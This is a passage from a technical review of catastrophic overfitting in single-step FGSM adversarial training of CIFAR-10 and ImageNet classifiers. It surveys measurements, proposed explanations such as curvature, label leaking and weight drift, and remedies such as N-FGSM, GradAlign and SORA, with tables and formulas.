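For *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Over three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images, measured once per epoch, dropped from 45% to 0.5% from one epoch to the next. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. The next table compares the last weights saved before the collapse with those saved 100 batches later.

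| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

By the same conversion as before, the share of signs on which the two attacks agreed fell from about 91% to half, the level expected of two random patterns. The sharp part of the fall took only 75 batches, measured from weights saved every 25 batches.

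Pan also reports an early warning. In a second set of measurements, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the cosine was still 0.82 within 100 batches of the collapse. The second set of curves is smoothed, which spreads a sudden change over more batches, so the real warning may be shorter. Measurements taken once per epoch gave no reliable warning. Statistics that often signal an approaching sudden change did so before only three of 11 collapses, and 15-point gaps between FGSM and PGD accuracy also appeared in runs that did not collapse.

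Images became vulnerable at different times. Of the validation images that the network initially classified correctly under attack, 16% lost their resistance at least 100 batches before the median image. In these images, the true class had started with a smaller lead over the highest-scoring wrong class (a median of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest). Many of the same images failed early in a second, independent run, and the order in which images failed had a rank correlation of 0.48 between the two runs.

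A short attack can miss the collapse entirely. While accuracy under PGD-10 was collapsing, accuracy under a three-step attack with step size 2/255 rose to 86%. Three such steps cover at most 6/255, so an attack starting from the clean image can't reach the edge of the box and would be a weak test of any network. But this limit was the same before the collapse, so it can't explain the rise in accuracy, which is more likely due to gradient masking.

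Even a ten-step attack doesn't always reveal the collapse. One of Pan's runs with a different training loss ended with 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images, but 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.57% under AutoAttack on the test images. Pan thinks the gap arose because the validation images had become too easy for the network. But the tests also differed in the number of steps, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

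Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tracked a collapse over four epochs of 196 batches each. The network was robust for the first 140 batches. By batch 392, its accuracy under PGD-10 had reached zero, and FGSM steps of every length had become about equally ineffective. After that, short FGSM steps began to work again. A step one-fifth of the usual length fooled the network more often than the full step did, the reverse of what happens on a network that has not collapsed. The training attack always took the full step, so it missed these closer adversarial examples.

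### What brings a collapse on

The perturbation budget has the clearest effect on whether training collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 30 epochs with a cyclic learning rate, while Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 100 and 150. The table shows the largest budget at which CIFAR-10 training didn't collapse.

| Training schedule | FGSM from the clean image | FGSM from a random start |
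|---|---|---|
| 30 epochs, cyclic | 6/255 | 9/255 |
| 200 epochs, stepwise | 5/255 | 8/255 |

In both cases the random start raised the limit by 3/255 but didn't remove it. At 10/255, random-start training with the cyclic schedule ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. The usual test budget of 8/255 falls just inside the range where the random start helps, which makes the method look safer than it is.

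A longer step also causes collapse. With a budget of 8/255 and a random start, Wong and colleagues got better results as they lengthened the step to 10/255, but no robustness with steps above 11/255. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's longer runs, training collapsed with any step they tried above 8/255, so the recommended 10/255 was too long. At a budget of 16/255, the longest safe step was again 8/255. Without a random start, at a budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 36.38% with a step of 5/255 and 0.11% with a step of 6/255. The length of the training step therefore seems to matter more than the nominal budget, although two budgets are too few to be sure.

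Longer training gives a collapse more time to occur. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, trained for 110 epochs on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM training collapsed at epoch 20, and a random start delayed the collapse to about epoch 70. When training collapsed, the share of training images on which the training attack could fool the model dropped sharply. Wong and colleagues had trained for only 15 to 30 epochs, so their success may come partly from finishing early.

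The learning-rate schedule also affects when training collapses, as Wong and colleagues noted, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the number of epochs because most researchers change both together. Plain FGSM training at 8/255 collapsed at epoch 13 in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, 19 in Wang and colleagues', 20 in Jia and colleagues' and about 23 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's.

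Near the limit, whether a run collapses depends on chance. Pan's single-step method, without its safeguard, collapsed in two of four runs that differed only in their random seed. Adding extra measurements during training changed the sequence of random numbers, and therefore which runs collapsed. Wong and colleagues retrained an MNIST network ten times with Tramèr and colleagues' version of the random step. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so the result of a single run could be far from the average. The 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues had reported for their MNIST network may therefore reflect chance in one run as much as the method. With a uniform random start and a full step, robust accuracy averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

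The collapse can also happen in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it at 10/255, around epoch 6, in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. On ImageNet, they saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, random-start training collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM training didn't, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. They didn't repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds, so this reversal could be due to chance.

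### Whether other cheap attacks have the same problem

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tried a one-step attack whose changes, unlike FGSM's, vary in size from image to image. It is based on DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. DeepFool treats the scores as linear, calculates how far the image must move to reach the nearest wrong class, and normally repeats this until the answer changes. The training version does this calculation once and moves the image 2% farther than the calculated distance, so images closer to a wrong class get smaller changes.

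Training with DeepFool also collapsed at 8/255, though not at 6/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, whereas FGSM training lost nearly all of it in one epoch. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggest that the decline was slower because the attack's changes gradually became smaller. The end states also differed. On the DeepFool-trained network, longer steps still fooled the network more often than shorter ones, but the attack no longer made its steps long enough.

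Whether such a slow decline counts as catastrophic overfitting depends on the definition. Pan counts a collapse only if PGD-10 accuracy falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. A fall spread over 29 epochs would probably not meet the first condition. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli count it because the outcome is the same: the network resists the attack it was trained on but no stronger ones.

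A second attack step usually prevents the collapse at 8/255, but it requires three gradients per image instead of two. Wang and colleagues trained with two, four and eight PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and saw no collapse. Jia and colleagues saw none in 110 epochs of two-step training. But Qin and colleagues had earlier trained with two steps at the same perturbation budget and ended with 0.0% robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust two-step network at 8/255 using Wong and colleagues' training schedule and attack steps half the size of the budget, so Qin and colleagues' failure probably came from their training settings.

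In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, two-step training and free training also collapsed, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM training did. They report no such collapse for PGD-10. Collapse can therefore occur even when the training attack uses more than one gradient, but a better attack raises the budget at which it happens.

### Robust overfitting, a slower decline

Multi-step adversarial training has a different problem with a similar name, robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to in 2020. Robust accuracy on test images peaks and then gradually declines as training goes on. This is ordinary overfitting, in which the network fits its attacked training images too closely. The training attack still works, and the network keeps most of its robustness.

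One of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments shows both kinds of decline. They trained for 200 epochs at 8/255 with a random-start FGSM attack, and scaled up each perturbation to match the size of a plain FGSM one. The table compares the best weights saved during training with the final weights at each of two step sizes.

| Step before lengthening | Clean accuracy, best and final | Accuracy under PGD, best and final |
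|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 85.54%, 85.41% | 43.8%, 36.4% |
| 8/255 | 84.42%, 90.17% | 45.35%, 10.09% |

With the 6/255 step, the network lost 7.4 points of robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy hardly changed. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli don't class this as a collapse, and the drop looks like robust overfitting. With the 8/255 step, robust accuracy fell by 35 points and clean accuracy rose by almost six, as in other collapses.

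Networks that avoid the sudden collapse can still lose robustness gradually. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with FGSM and a penalty that keeps the gradient nearly constant across the box. These networks didn't collapse even in 200 epochs, but their robust accuracy on test images fell slightly when training went beyond 30 epochs.

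## Explanations of catastrophic overfitting

Researchers agree that after a collapse, adversarial examples still exist close to the training images but the one-step attack no longer finds them. They disagree about why. Proposed explanations include curvature in the loss, certain features of the data, label information hidden in the attack's perturbation, and drift in the weights. Most of these change at about the same time as the collapse, so timing alone can't separate causes from symptoms. The most informative experiments deliberately change one factor and record whether the collapse comes earlier, later or not at all.

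### Gradients that stop agreeing

FGSM is exact when the gradient is the same everywhere in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore compared the gradient at each clean image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ in its box, and averaged the cosine similarity between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

They call this quantity gradient alignment. It is 1 when the loss is linear throughout the box, and close to 0 when the gradients at the two points are nearly perpendicular. Unlike computing the local linearity error $\gamma$, computing it takes only two gradients per image and no search for the worst point.

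On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, gradient alignment was 0.85 before training began. When training collapsed, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and accuracy under PGD fell with it. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, where training didn't collapse, alignment declined gradually.

The collapse is easier to examine in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. After the collapse, one filter resembled a Laplace filter, which responds to differences between neighbouring pixels and so amplifies fine-grained noise. That filter and the weights that pass on its output kept growing until the end of training. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

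One filter can do this because of the ReLUs. The filter looks at many patches of the image, and only the patches whose unit is switched on contribute to the gradient. For a network with one filter and equal outgoing weights, the alignment is

$$\frac{\text{share of units on at both points}}{\sqrt{(\text{share on at } x) \times (\text{share on at } x+\eta)}}$$

The Laplace-like filter left most units off on a clean image, but a little noise switched on nearly half of them. Suppose 2% of units are on for the clean image and 50% for the noisy one, and half of the original 2% stay on, so that 1% of all units are on for both. The alignment is then $0.01/\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.5} = 0.1$, so the two gradients are nearly orthogonal even though the images look the same.

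Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't trace the collapse of deep networks to particular filters, but they found that penalizing low gradient alignment prevented it, even at a perturbation budget of 32/255. This is good evidence that the loss has to become locally nonlinear before FGSM training can collapse, but it doesn't explain why training makes the loss nonlinear. They also proved that a large enough single-layer network has an alignment of at least 0.5 at random initialization. This helps explain why FGSM training works at the start, though the proof doesn't cover what happens later.

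### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by making the training images more varied. Plain FGSM trains the network only on the corners of the box of allowed perturbations, whereas a random start also produces images inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD-10 images after moving every pixel value to an edge of the box. Networks trained only on these corners reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD-10 training. Variety was therefore unnecessary, provided that the attack produced a good corner.

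They proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the change smaller. With a step of $a$ times the budget, followed by clipping, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value is

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}a^3}$$

Wong and colleagues recommend a step of $a$ = 1.25, which gives a change of $0.89\varepsilon$, or about 7/255 at a budget of 8/255. At $a$ = 2, the change is as large as plain FGSM's, which is consistent with the collapse they saw with a step of 16/255. The linear prediction is usually more accurate for smaller changes.

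With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, while the full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%. But a step of 7/255 from the clean image is the same as plain FGSM training at a budget of 7/255, and without early stopping, such training worked only up to 6/255 in the same paper. Random-start training worked up to 9/255, where its typical change is about 8/255, so perturbation length can't be the whole explanation. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) also cites a later method that avoided collapse with larger perturbations.

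A random start may also help training to recover from collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) compared two random-start runs of 30 epochs. In measurements taken once per epoch, one run collapsed around epoch 26 and the other seemed never to collapse. But when they measured accuracy every ten batches over the last five epochs, the second run had also suddenly lost its robustness, then regained it within a few batches.

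To test whether recovery mattered most, Li and colleagues removed the random start and trained with PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped sharply. The network collapsed briefly several times and recovered each time, while an ordinary random-start run collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. Combining the random start with the PGD batches made collapses much rarer than using the PGD batches alone, so a random start seems to prevent some collapses as well as help the network recover from others. However, a random start isn't reliable in long runs. Li and colleagues tried 25 random seeds for a planned 100 epochs, and every run collapsed before epoch 70.

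These recoveries show that the network doesn't lose everything it had learned about resisting PGD when it collapses, at least not at first, because a few batches of training with a working attack bring the robustness back.

### Adversarial examples partway along the step

FGSM training uses only the perturbed image at the end of the step. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) found that a collapsed network may classify an image correctly at both ends of the FGSM step but wrongly somewhere between them. They call this decision boundary distortion. To measure it, they took the images classified correctly at both ends, tested 100 points along each step, and calculated the share of images with at least one misclassified point.

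In a random-start run at 8/255, distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD-7 fell sharply. The distortion disappeared between about epochs 45 and 72, and robustness returned. Then the distortion came back and robustness was lost for the rest of the run. Networks trained with PGD-2 or TRADES showed no distortion. Because distortion and robustness changed together in both directions, the run is better evidence of a link between them than a single drop would be.

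Kim and colleagues attribute catastrophic overfitting to the fixed length of the FGSM step rather than its direction. They found that training didn't collapse when they checked several points along the FGSM direction and stopped at the first one that fooled the network.

The step's direction can fail too. When accuracy under PGD-10 first reached zero in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, FGSM steps of every length were about equally ineffective, so few images can have been misclassified partway along the step. Their DeepFool training, which adapted the step's length to each image, also collapsed. Distortion may therefore be a common result of the collapse without being present in every phase.

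Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, looked at the training images on which the attack backfires. They define an abnormal adversarial example as one whose loss is lower after the attack's gradient step than before it:

$$L(x + \eta + \delta) < L(x + \eta), \qquad \delta = \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

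Here $\eta$ is the random start. (Despite the name, such an image does not have to fool the network.) FGSM's full step on the two-pixel loss from earlier is an example, with $\eta = 0$.

At a budget of 16/255, random-start training collapsed in epoch 9. A few abnormal examples had appeared before then, but their number was 19 times as high in epoch 9 and about 66 times as high in epoch 10. Over 18 batches in epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

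Lin and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Training on an abnormal example lowers the loss at a point where it was already low, which makes the loss surface more curved and produces more abnormal examples. To test this, they left the abnormal examples out of training, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training on these examples therefore speeds up the collapse but is not necessary for it.

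They also argue from the order of events. The attack's effect on the scores of abnormal examples grew sharply in epoch 9, and its effect on other images did so one epoch later. The two changes were only one measurement apart, during a collapse that took 18 batches, so their order in the data is weak evidence of which came first. A few abnormal examples also do not necessarily mean that a collapse is coming, since FGSM can overshoot on undefended networks too.

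### Patterns added to the training images

Strong curvature in the loss explains how the attack fails, but not what causes the curvature. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. They suspected that a network collapses when it can classify images using easy features that an attacker can disturb, without learning harder features that would survive an attack.

To test this, they added such a feature to CIFAR-10. They made a pattern of +1s and −1s for each class from slowly varying waves, scaled it by $\beta$, and added it to every image of that class. Where the patterns of two classes differ, they are $2\beta$ apart, so an attacker has to move those pixel values by $\beta$ to reach the midpoint. The pattern therefore reliably identifies the class when $\beta$ is far above the budget $\varepsilon$, but the attacker can easily overwrite it when $\beta$ is far below $\varepsilon$.

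They trained ResNet-18 networks with FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which training on the original images didn't collapse. Weak patterns made little difference, and strong ones made the network highly robust. When $\beta$ was close to $\varepsilon$, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero. The same intervention also caused collapse on other datasets, including CIFAR-100, and in a larger network.

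Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then tested the networks on images without patterns and on images carrying the pattern of a wrong class, to see what the networks relied on. With $\beta$ = 8/255 and $\varepsilon$ = 6/255, the network from ordinary training used only the patterns, while the PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original image. The FGSM-trained network used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, and then used only the patterns.

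In the same runs, curvature (how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes) rose steeply before epoch 8 under both FGSM and PGD training. After that it levelled off with PGD, but with FGSM it kept rising until it was about 100 times as high. Curvature followed a similar course on the original CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where FGSM training collapses even without added patterns. Some of the curvature thus seems to be part of learning a robust solution, and FGSM training, which relies on a linear prediction, can't limit it.

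They attribute the early rise to the network needing a more curved function to combine the two kinds of features. In a control experiment, they removed the part of each image that overlapped with the patterns, then added the patterns. The network could then use the patterns without interference from the image, and training didn't collapse at any tested combination of $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$. Curvature stayed low with both FGSM and PGD. This supports the explanation, although removing the overlap also makes the classification task easier.

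The features that play this role in ordinary photographs are harder to identify. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used a low-pass filter to remove fine detail from CIFAR-10 images, and the table shows robust accuracy with and without the filter.

| Training attack | Budget ε | Original images | Without fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
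| PGD | 16/255 | 29.2% | 28.4% |

At 8/255, removing fine detail prevented the collapse with little harm to PGD training, which fits the noise-amplifying filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found. At 16/255, removing it didn't help. Smooth patterns and random ones could also cause a collapse, so fine detail can't be the only kind of feature involved.

### A label hidden in the attack

He, Li and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, building on the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had noticed years earlier. They propose that a collapse happens when the network learns to recognize labels in the patterns its own gradients produce. They call this self-fitting.

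They tested it by attacking each image with a randomly chosen label in place of the true one, and counting how often the network predicted that random label. Guessing would match the random label 10% of the time, and a working attack should lower that rate, because it pushes the image away from the label it uses. After a collapse at 16/255, the network predicted the random label more than 90% of the time. At 8/255, the highest rate was about 40%.

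He et al. also tested one image with increasingly long steps. Short steps fooled the network, but near the full length the network output whichever label the attacker had used. This would explain why the network makes mistakes partway along the step, since it had learned to recognize the pattern only at about the strength used in training.

Much of the collapsed network's ability to classify FGSM images depended on a single channel. In a ResNet-18 that had collapsed at 8/255, He and colleagues removed the one of the 64 first-layer channels whose output varied most. Accuracy on FGSM images fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. Doing the same to a network that hadn't collapsed lowered FGSM accuracy from 50.0% to 47.4%. When they resumed training the collapsed network without the channel, it quickly regained resistance to PGD and kept it for some epochs before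 collapsing again.

These experiments are convincing evidence that a collapsed network can read the label, but weaker evidence that reading it starts the collapse. The network gave the random label more often as training continued, but this increase was gradual, whereas robustness disappears within an epoch or two. The ability to read labels may therefore develop mostly after the attack has failed. Even at 8/255, the network followed the random label only 40% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network also failed against multi-step attacks, even though its training attack never used the true label.

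*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small mark, the trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to associate it with a chosen class. The paper suggests that, after a collapse, the FGSM patterns for each class share a component that works as a weak trigger.

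They kept a running average of the patterns for each class and penalized the network when new patterns resembled it. In random-start training at 16/255, a ResNet-18's final accuracy under PGD-10 was 0.00% without the penalty and 33.99% with it. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 0.00% and 16.57%.

Their other measurements fit the trigger explanation less well. The patterns for different classes were clearly separate at epoch 5, while training was stable, and overlapped completely at epoch 20, after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues infer that the trigger makes up only a small part of each pattern. If so, the main evidence for a shared trigger is that the penalty stabilizes training, which it could also do in some other way.

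### Weights that drift

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan asks where the collapsed network lies in relation to the robust one. During plain FGSM training at 8/255, Pan kept a running average $\bar{w}$ of the weights $w$, with a memory of roughly the last 2,000 batches. The average stayed robust throughout the collapse, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan then moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights:

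$$w(s) = \bar{w} + s\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

Pan did this for 12 pairs of weights, six from before the collapse and six from after, and recomputed the training attack at each point along the line. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% on any path. On the six paths from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, with a sharp bend between $s$ = 0.6 and $s$ = 0.8.

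Pan concludes from this that training can't correct the drift, because the training loss barely changes along the way. The collapse is by definition a loss of resistance to PGD that doesn't show up in the loss under FGSM, so the nearly constant training loss is unsurprising. The more interesting findings are that no high-loss barrier separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones, and that the collapsed weights don't have a lower training loss.

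The second finding is hard to reconcile with the sharp rise in accuracy on FGSM images that usually accompanies a collapse. Label smoothing may make the improvement look smaller than it is. Pan's networks were trained with smoothing of 0.4. If the plotted loss includes it, then under the usual definition the lowest possible loss is about 1.44, while assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives 2.30. A change of 7.5% from a loss of 1.8 would cover about a sixth of that range.

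This is also a single preprint, and the effect depends on how Pan measured it. The network's normalization layers store averages of their inputs, and Pan recalculated these averages before each test. Without that step, the entire effect disappears. The paper supports its account with three propositions that it calls informal, and one of them looks wrong. The proposition is that if the weights wander without a steady direction, their running average settles down during training. That would be true of the average step, but the average of the weights themselves would wander too. Over a long random walk, the variance of that average is about a third of the variance of the final weights and grows in proportion to it.

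A running average with a short memory should therefore follow the weights after a delay, and the data partly support this. In four of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the average also collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later, while in the other seven it didn't collapse before training ended. Pan also acknowledges that plain FGSM training, which was used for the 12 paths, drifts in a steady direction, violating the proposition's assumption.

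The drift involves much more of the network than the single channel that He and colleagues removed. When Pan restored the parts of the network whose weights had changed most, accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The two results are compatible, because one channel may be enough to recognize FGSM's pattern even though resistance to PGD depends on weights throughout the network.

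### Causes and symptoms

Most of these accounts are compatible. Learning to combine easy and hard features makes the loss surface more curved, and FGSM training can't limit this curvature as PGD training does. When the curvature is high enough, following the gradient at the starting image no longer leads to a high loss. Low gradient alignment, abnormal examples and mistakes partway along the step all measure this failure. Once the attack has failed, nothing in the training loss stops the network from relying on easy features or on the attack's pattern.

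Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues have the best evidence of a cause, because their patterns produced a collapse at budgets that had not caused one before, and removing the overlap with the image prevented it. The alignment penalty identifies a step that the collapse seems to require. Abnormal examples and label-reading channels seem more likely to sustain or hasten a collapse than to cause it, since removing either one only delayed it. Moving along Pan's line doesn't change how training proceeds, so it describes the result but can't establish what caused the drift.

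Researchers still disagree about whether the network gains anything by collapsing. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the collapse a learning shortcut, and Runqi Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes it to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that replace genuine robustness. A shortcut should lower the training loss, and Pan found no such improvement. Plotting the loss along Pan's paths without label smoothing would be a simple check. Li and colleagues also observed brief collapses, which show that training can sometimes undo the damage, perhaps because a random start occasionally makes the attack work again.

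Researchers also disagree about the attack's pattern after a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe it as meaningless because it no longer resembles the patterns they had added, while He and colleagues found that it can carry the label. The perturbation budget may explain much of the difference, since Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues examined patterns at 6/255, and He and colleagues found that the network followed the hidden label far more often at 16/255 than at 8/255.

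Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, attribute catastrophic overfitting to an imbalance between the attack and the weight updates, and report that the training loss correlates with the collapse. Almost any of the other proposed causes would produce such an imbalance. None of these explanations yet shows which features of ordinary CIFAR-10 images have the effect of the added patterns, or why training at 16/255 collapses even without fine detail.

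## Preventing catastrophic overfitting and what it costs

Researchers have found many ways to prevent catastrophic overfitting but do not agree on what causes it. Most remedies keep a single-step attack and change one other part of training, such as the noise added before the gradient step, the shape of the loss or the weights. A remedy is worth using if it keeps most of FGSM's speed and loses little of PGD's robustness. Plain FGSM training takes two forward and two backward passes per image, and PGD-10 training takes eleven of each.

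### More noise

The random start that Wong and colleagues proposed needs no extra passes, but it fails in long runs and at larger budgets. N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues published in 2022, draws the noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result back into the box:

$$x' = x + \eta, \quad \eta_i \text{ uniform between } -k\varepsilon \text{ and } k\varepsilon, \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

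with $k$ above 1. Suppose $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 8 pixel levels and $k$ = 2. A pixel value of 100 with noise of +12 goes to 112, and a step up takes it to 120. Clipping would have put it back to 108. The network therefore trains on images well outside the box in which it will later face attacks.

If the step's direction doesn't depend on the noise, the root-mean-square change in this example is $\varepsilon\sqrt{4/3 + 1} \approx 1.53\varepsilon$, compared with $0.89\varepsilon$ for Wong and colleagues' version. N-FGSM therefore can't work by making the changes smaller, which is how Andriushchenko and Flammarion explained the benefit of a random start.

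Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, suggest that noise helps because it varies how far the attack moves the image. They took a CIFAR-10 network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. When they stepped against the gradient, accuracy was high at 2/255 and dropped sharply at 6/255. A network that always trains at one distance can learn a low loss there and a high loss between that distance and the original image.

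### Penalties on the loss

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, adds a penalty to FGSM training when the gradient changes direction inside the box. For one image, training minimizes

$$L(x + \delta) + \lambda\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the FGSM change, $\eta$ is random noise within the budget and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket is 1 minus the gradient alignment at that image. It ignores the size of the gradients, so it doesn't stop the loss from being steep.

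Each training step computes the gradient at the clean image, which is used for both the attack and the penalty, and then a second gradient at the random point. It then runs the attacked image through the network and updates the weights. The update is the slowest part because the penalty is computed from gradients, and lowering it requires differentiating through a backward pass (double backpropagation). On average, this made training three times as slow as with plain FGSM.

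NuAT compares the network's scores on clean and attacked images instead of its gradients. It arranges the score differences for the whole batch in a matrix and penalizes the sum of that matrix's singular values (its nuclear norm). This needs four forward passes but only two backward passes, with no double backpropagation.

### Stored perturbations and hidden labels

Jia and colleagues' method, FGSM-PGI, changes where the attack starts. For each training image, it keeps a perturbation based on gradient information accumulated over earlier epochs. When the image comes up again, the attack takes one step from that perturbation. Training also penalizes differences between the network's predictions at the start and end of the step. If the weights change slowly, this is a little like running a PGD attack with one step per epoch.

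Preventing catastrophic overfitting with FGSM-PGI takes extra memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured a peak of 18.57 GB for FGSM-PGI and 4.56 GB for plain FGSM. Storing one 32-bit number for every pixel value in the 100,000 64×64 training images takes 4.9 GB, so the difference is nearly three copies of the training set.

LIET, which Chao Pan, Tang and colleagues published in 2025, removes label information during training so that the network has less chance to infer the label from the attack's pattern. On CIFAR-10, LIET used almost exactly as much memory as plain FGSM.

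### A step length that follows the curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates how far the attack can step before the loss stops rising. Write $p$ for the signs of the gradient $g$, and suppose that the loss is quadratic along $p$. A trial step of length $\alpha$ leads to a new gradient $g'$. The slope along $p$ was $\sum_i |g_i|$ at the start and is $\sum_i p_i g'_i$ after the step. If the slope keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at

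$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i p_i g'_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

In the earlier example of overshoot, the slope started at 0.5 per pixel level and fell by 0.1 with every level. After a trial step of two levels the slope is 0.3, so $r$ = 0.6 and $\alpha^*$ = 2/0.4 = 5 levels, which is where the loss peaked. If $r$ is 1 or more, the slope isn't falling, and the attack uses the longest step allowed.

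SORA gets $g'$ almost for free. Training already runs a backward pass on the attacked image to adjust the weights, and continuing that pass back to the pixels gives the second gradient. By then the attack on that batch is over, so SORA uses the estimate for the next batch. One training step goes as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget and compute the gradient there.
2. Give each pixel value its own step length, drawn uniformly between 0 and $\alpha^*$, and move it along its gradient sign without clipping to the box.
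3. Run the attacked image forward and backward to get the gradients for the weights and the pixels.
4. Adjust the weights, update a running average of $r$, and compute $\alpha^*$ for the next batch.

For stability, Teymourian and colleagues replace the trial length in the formula with a constant 0.02 (about 5/255) and cap $\alpha^*$ at $2\varepsilon$. At a budget of 8/255, the step therefore equals this cap whenever the average $r$ is above about 0.68.

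On CIFAR-10 it stayed there for almost the whole run, so SORA was in effect another noise method and did about as well as N-FGSM (43.83% and 43.95% under AutoAttack on one network). The adaptive step mattered on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of bowel tissue. SORA kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM kept 1.90%. Without the adaptive step, SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%.

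That comparison favours SORA somewhat, because Teymourian and colleagues chose two of its settings on PathMNIST. They also searched for better settings for several rival methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the usual datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet-28, SORA (14.31%) was less robust than N-FGSM (16.58%), which contradicts the claim that it consistently matches or beats the best fast methods.

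The cosine between the two gradients can also be used to warn of catastrophic overfitting, and it takes little compute. In one FGSM run it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Li and colleagues switch briefly to PGD when robustness drops, which they detect with regular PGD tests. The cosine could replace those tests.

### Free training and two-step PGD

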